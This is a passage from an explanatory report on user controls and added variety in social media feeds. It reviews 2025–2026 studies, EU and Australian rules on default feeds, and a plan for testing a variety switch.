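Sliders limit users to the categories that a designer has thought of. Language models now let people describe the feed they want in ordinary words, but many descriptions leave out something important. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe a feed, which the researchers then built from posts on Bluesky. A chatbot then interviewed some participants, asking what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and what would make a post welcome or unwelcome. The others got similar instructions but revised their descriptions on their own.

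After the interview, 48% of participants preferred the new feed to the one from their first description, 29% preferred the old one and 23% were neutral. People who revised their descriptions alone were split almost evenly, so the interview seems to have helped more than a second attempt did. People whose first descriptions had left out their particular tastes gained the most. But participants compared the new feed with one they had described unaided, so these figures don't show that they would prefer it to a platform's usual feed.

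*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) compared feeds built from people's stated values with X's own ranking. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, the researchers reordered each person's X feed using the same 19 basic values as Epstein and colleagues. Participants in the first experiment stated their values in a questionnaire, and those in the second adjusted controls and watched the feed change. Participants then had to pick out the reordered feed from an unlabelled pair.

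People could tell the two feeds apart, though less reliably when they had combined several values. Across 188 reordered feeds, the average rank correlation with X's order was 0.06, which means that the two rankings agreed on the order of only about 53% of pairs of posts. The controls therefore changed feeds a great deal and users could recognise the change, but this doesn't show that they would want to use the reordered feeds every day.

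People's preferences also change, but their clicks keep pulling the feed back towards old habits. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, describe a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to reflect as they watch. If someone watches several gaming videos and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest adding "video games" to a list of things to avoid. It hides videos that match the list. For topics the user wants more of, it searches for, watches and likes videos in a background tab to retrain YouTube's recommendations, and sometimes inserts videos directly into the feed.

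The researchers tested Compass for ten days on 15 people recruited through personal contacts. Eight used the full version, and seven used a version with the same settings but no prompts or continuous adjustment. Videos that matched users' requests made up 49.3% of the feed with the full version and 20.3% with the simpler one. Some of that gap is by design, because the full version inserted 107 videos itself. Users of the full version also felt more in control. They gave higher ratings for time well spent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

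Barua and colleagues suggest that Compass improved the match without reducing variety, because they found no significant difference in variety between the groups. With eight people in one group and seven in the other, they could reliably have detected only a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so the full version could have narrowed feeds considerably without their noticing.

In *Bonsai*, El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) tested a more demanding tool at Princeton University, also with 15 people. Over several weeks, Bluesky users described a feed, chose its sources, wrote instructions about what to include, and decided how much relevance, recency and popularity should count. They found new material and filtered out posts they didn't want, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to, which some enjoyed and others found tiring. Their comments suggest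 that a mix of chosen and engagement-based content might suit people better than either alone.

User controls make feeds match what users ask for, which won't necessarily make them more varied. Someone who asks only for football will get a narrow feed, and personalisation will still have caused it. The control solves the problem if the concern about filter bubbles is that users have no say in what they see, but it may make the problem worse if the concern is that citizens lose touch with public affairs.

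### Controls that few people use

A control can work well for the people who use it but barely change a platform if few people do. Barua and colleagues cite research showing that people rarely use the controls platforms provide, and that only a small fraction of users build a custom feed where they can. Popowski and colleagues note that Bluesky has tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users, so choosing someone else's feed may be more practical for most people than building one.

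Users can easily forget a control. Researchers walked seven people through the simpler version of Compass and paid them $80 each, but together they refined their preferences only once in ten days. One of the seven forgot that the tool existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". The eight people who got prompts refined their preferences 92 times.

Suppose a control raises the effective number of topics in a user's feed from 5 to 8, but only 2% of people turn it on. The average across the platform rises only to 5.06. The people who turn it on may be those who already wanted variety, in which case the narrowest feeds don't change. A platform that advertises a control should report how many people use it and what their feeds looked like beforehand, as well as how satisfied its users are.

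### Adding variety automatically

Variety added automatically reaches people who never open a settings page. In a February 2026 press release, *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, the University of Rochester presents more randomness as a modest change that could soften echo chambers. The release describes an experiment with 163 people on simulated social media channels. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (Proma, Baten and colleagues, 2024), gives the details.

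Participants went through five rounds in about an hour. In each round, they gave a statement about spending on climate change a rating from 1 to 7, read three other people's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. They also chose three people to follow. One group got suggestions of people with similar views and saw the answers of everyone they followed. The other group got random suggestions, and in the next round saw answers from only one of the people they had chosen, along with answers from two others picked at random.

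| | Similar people | Random people |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that participants revised | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Answers that included "I did not change my mind" | 83.9% | 75.9% |
| Average distance from the views of people they followed | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| Average distance from the views of people they passed over | 1.23 | 2.10 |

The difference in how often people revised their ratings was not statistically significant. With random people, a rough 95% interval runs from 2 percentage points fewer revisions to 11 points more. The true interval is wider, because each person gave several ratings and people in the same session influenced each other.

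According to the press release, users "become more open to differing views" with more randomness. The main evidence is that people in the random group followed others whose views were further from their own. But the random group also had more people with distant views to choose from. Someone who always follows the three most similar people on offer will follow people with more distant views if the list is random, without becoming any more open. Participants in the random group still favoured people like themselves, since the people they passed over had views much further from their own than the people they followed.

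Participants in the experiment commented on whether and why they had changed their minds, which doesn't show whether they liked the mix. Liu and colleagues cite two earlier studies of how users react to variety. In a 2010 study by Munson and Resnick, people were dissatisfied with lists of articles they disagreed with. When they agreed with most of the list, some were more satisfied and others were not, so the researchers distinguished "diversity-seeking" readers from "challenge-averse" ones. In a 2005 study by Ziegler and colleagues, the perceived value of recommendations first rose with added variety and then fell. An average effect of zero on satisfaction could therefore combine people who welcomed the change with people who disliked it, or too little added variety with too much.

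Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that, in an experiment using Bluesky, an algorithm called "diversified extremity" showed people less contentious content than engagement-based ranking did, and that people still had a positive experience. The chronological feed had the same results, so the benefit may have come from dropping engagement-based ranking, and the added variety may have contributed little.

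### Chronological feeds and the law

A feed of followed accounts has the advantage of showing a user posts from people she chose to follow, even if she rarely clicks on them. In Levy's Facebook experiment, people subscribed to news outlets from the other political side, but the platform did not treat all subscriptions alike. According to the American Economic Association's summary, liberals who subscribed to left-leaning MSNBC saw more posts from it than liberals who subscribed to right-leaning Fox News saw from Fox. A chronological feed would show every post from either channel to anyone who scrolled far enough.

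A chronological feed can fail as a remedy because the accounts a person follows may be one-sided, and accounts that post constantly crowd out the rest. It also does little for someone on a video app who follows hardly anyone. In the experiments described earlier, moving people to a chronological feed reduced the time they spent on Facebook and Instagram but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

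Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that is not based on profiling. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests. The rule took effect for the first designated platforms in August 2023. Platforms don't have to make the non-profiled version the default. It also doesn't have to be chronological, so a feed that shows everyone the platform's most popular posts could comply. Such a feed would avoid a filter bubble but could still show a narrow range of content.

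Australia plans to go further by regulating what people see when they open an app. The government announced the plan on 8 September 2026 in *My feed, My Way*, a press release from the Prime Minister. Platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose a default feed that either includes personalised recommendations or shows the friends and creators they follow. The communications minister said the choice is for people over 16 and that platforms will have to respect it.

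Parliament passed the law, the Digital Duty of Care Act, on 25 November by 97 votes to 43. Anadolu Ajansı's *Avustralya'da dijital güvenlik tedbirlerini içeren yasa tasarısı parlamentodan onay aldı* (2026) reports that it should take effect in late 2027, and that the opposition leader has promised to try to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. The government still has to write the rules on which services must offer the choice and how the controls will work, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026).

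The government's announcement doesn't mention chronological order, although some coverage, including Hutchinson's *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (2026), describes the plan as a move to chronological defaults. GeekRadar points out that the plan leaves open how platforms will order posts from followed accounts, so a platform might still be able to rank them by predicted engagement. Such a feed would exclude recommended posts from strangers, but it could also hide a friend whose posts the user seldom clicks on, which was Pariser's original complaint.

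The effect will also depend on what happens when someone ignores the notification. According to Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, most experts would have preferred personalised recommendations to be off unless users asked for them. People seldom change defaults, so if they can dismiss the notice and keep their recommendations, far fewer may end up with a feed of accounts they follow than if they had to choose.

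The law could also produce good evidence if platforms sent the notices in random order over several months. Suppose 40% of people who have received the notice use the followed-accounts feed, compared with 5% of those still waiting, and the first group spends an average of 3.5 fewer minutes a day on the app. The notice has led an extra 35% of people to use that feed, so those who switched because of it spend about 10 fewer minutes a day on average (3.5 / 0.35). This calculation assumes that the notice affects people only through their choice of feed, so it would be wrong if the notice also made people think about how much time they spend scrolling.

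### Planning a test of added variety

A team testing a "more variety" switch should first write down a claim that the results could contradict, such as "Over eight weeks, replacing a fifth of posts with posts on unfamiliar topics makes what adult users see more varied, without lowering their satisfaction by more than 0.1 SD." To support the second half, the whole 95% confidence interval for the effect on satisfaction has to lie above −0.1 SD, which a non-significant drop doesn't guarantee.

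The team could use a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues built, and assign volunteers at random to three groups.

| Group | What happens to a fifth of the posts |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The extension replaces them with other posts on topics the user already sees |
| Variety on | It replaces them with posts on topics she rarely sees, unless she turns the switch off |
| Variety offered | The same as the comparison group, unless she turns the switch on |

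Replacing posts in every group separates the effect of variety from the effect of disrupting the feed. The two kinds of replacement should be equally popular and equally civil, or the team might be testing the effect of post quality instead. Comparing the "on" and "offered" groups shows how much depends on the default. The team must analyse everyone in their original group, including people who change the setting, because those who turn variety off probably liked it least.

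### Recording exposure, satisfaction and harm

The extension is certain to make the feed somewhat more varied. Suppose the posts in a user's feed are evenly divided among five topics. If the extension replaces a fifth of them with posts spread evenly over ten new topics, the effective number of topics rises from 5 to about 9.5, even if she scrolls past every added post. The team therefore needs to record how long each post stays on the screen as well as whether it appeared.

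| Outcome | Measure |
|---|---|
| Variety shown | Effective number of topics in 200 posts a week, drawn at random from those that reached the screen |
| Variety viewed | The same, for posts that stayed on the screen for at least two seconds |
| Satisfaction | "How satisfied were you with what you saw today?", after randomly chosen sessions |
| Value of single posts | "Was this post worth your time?", for a random mix of added and ordinary posts |
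| Specific harms | Whether, in the past seven days, posts had upset the user, someone had harassed her, or she had stayed on longer than she meant to |
| A possible benefit | A short quiz on local news, if the added topics include it |

Researchers should name the variety of posts users view and user satisfaction as their main outcomes before collecting any data, so that they can't pick whichever result looks best. They should also record political viewpoints separately from topics, because posts about new hobbies would raise the number of topics without exposing users to opposing political views.

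By the formula given earlier, the team needs about 1,570 people per group to complete the last survey if it is to detect a difference of 0.1 SD in satisfaction. If only 40% do so, as in the experiment by Stray and colleagues, it has to recruit about 3,900 per group, or nearly 12,000 in all. A team that can recruit only 200 per group can still measure exposure, where the expected change is large, but it should say in advance that its sample is too small to reliably detect such a small difference in satisfaction.

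Another way to save money is to give each person both feeds in random order. If people's two ratings have a correlation of 0.6, about 630 people in total would be enough to compare two feeds. But the first feed may affect the second, because the platform keeps adjusting to what people click on. This design is therefore poorly suited to testing whether the effects last.

### After the switch is gone

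At the end of week eight, the team should remove the switch and stop replacing posts, but keep recording for at least another four weeks. Some of the effect may last, because users may have followed new accounts and the platform may have learned from their reactions to unfamiliar topics. Suppose the effective number of topics was 9.5 during the test and 5.8 afterwards, while the comparison group stayed at 5. Then 0.8 of the 4.5 increase, or about 18%, has lasted. If the number returns to 5, the switch works only while it is on, which may be good enough if the platform can leave it on.

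The team should ask about satisfaction again during this period, when people in the "on" group will have tried both feeds. It could then offer everyone the switch with neither setting as the default and record what they choose. It should also survey people who uninstalled the extension.

### Users whom variety could hurt

A narrow feed sometimes protects people. Someone recovering from an eating disorder may have spent months training an app not to show her diet videos, and a system that adds topics she rarely sees could bring them back. The same applies to gambling, alcohol, or pregnancy after a miscarriage. The extension should never add posts on such subjects, and users should be able to block any other topic before the test begins, without giving a reason.

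The main sample will probably be too small to show how the switch affects people at risk. If they make up a tenth of it, there will be about 157 per group, enough to detect only differences of about 0.32 SD or more. The team should therefore recruit more of them, with clinical advice, but only after a small pilot. It should ask them about the harm they are at risk of, and someone independent should review the reports of harm every week and be able to stop the test. Members of groups that often face abuse also need a separate analysis, because posts from unfamiliar communities may be more hostile to them than to the average user.

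### Reading the results

The two main outcomes can combine in four ways. In the table, "variety" means how varied the posts that people in the "on" group viewed were, compared with those the comparison group viewed.

| | Satisfaction up | Satisfaction down |
|---|---|---|
| **Variety up** | These users' feeds were narrower than they would like | Variety has a cost, which other benefits may or may not justify |
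| **Variety not up** | Users like something about the switch other than variety | The switch failed, and the idea behind it remains untested |

If variety and satisfaction both rise, the platform has a good case for turning the switch on by default, as long as reports of specific harms don't rise too. The result would also suggest that the ranking had predicted people's preferences poorly, though it would not show that the old feed had harmed them.

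If variety rises and satisfaction falls, ratings of individual posts can help explain why. Low ratings for only the added posts suggest that the extension chose badly, while lower ratings for all posts suggest that the mixture was tiring. A drop of 0.3 SD in the first fortnight that shrinks to 0.05 SD by week eight may mean that people got used to the change, as long as the unhappiest users did not leave. If the drop lasts, the experiment can't show whether a benefit such as a better score on the local news quiz justifies the lower satisfaction. People who care most about users' enjoyment and people who care most about an informed public could reasonably disagree about that.

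If people skip the added posts but enjoy having a switch, their satisfaction could rise without their viewing becoming more varied. If satisfaction also rises in the "offered" group, even though hardly anyone there has turned the switch on, the feeling of control is probably responsible. A company that reported only the satisfaction result could then claim to have fixed filter bubbles even though people's viewing was as narrow as before.

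If satisfaction falls and variety doesn't rise, the team should check the log before giving up on variety. Users may have turned the switch off on the first day, or scrolled past every added post. Adding fewer posts, or choosing topics closer to users' existing interests, might work better.

The satisfaction estimate may also be too close to zero to show a rise or a fall. If its interval runs from −0.06 to 0.08 SD, the team can say that variety didn't reduce average satisfaction by as much as 0.1 SD. If it runs from −0.25 to 0.15 SD, the test was too small to rule out a drop of that size, so the team can't say that users didn't mind.
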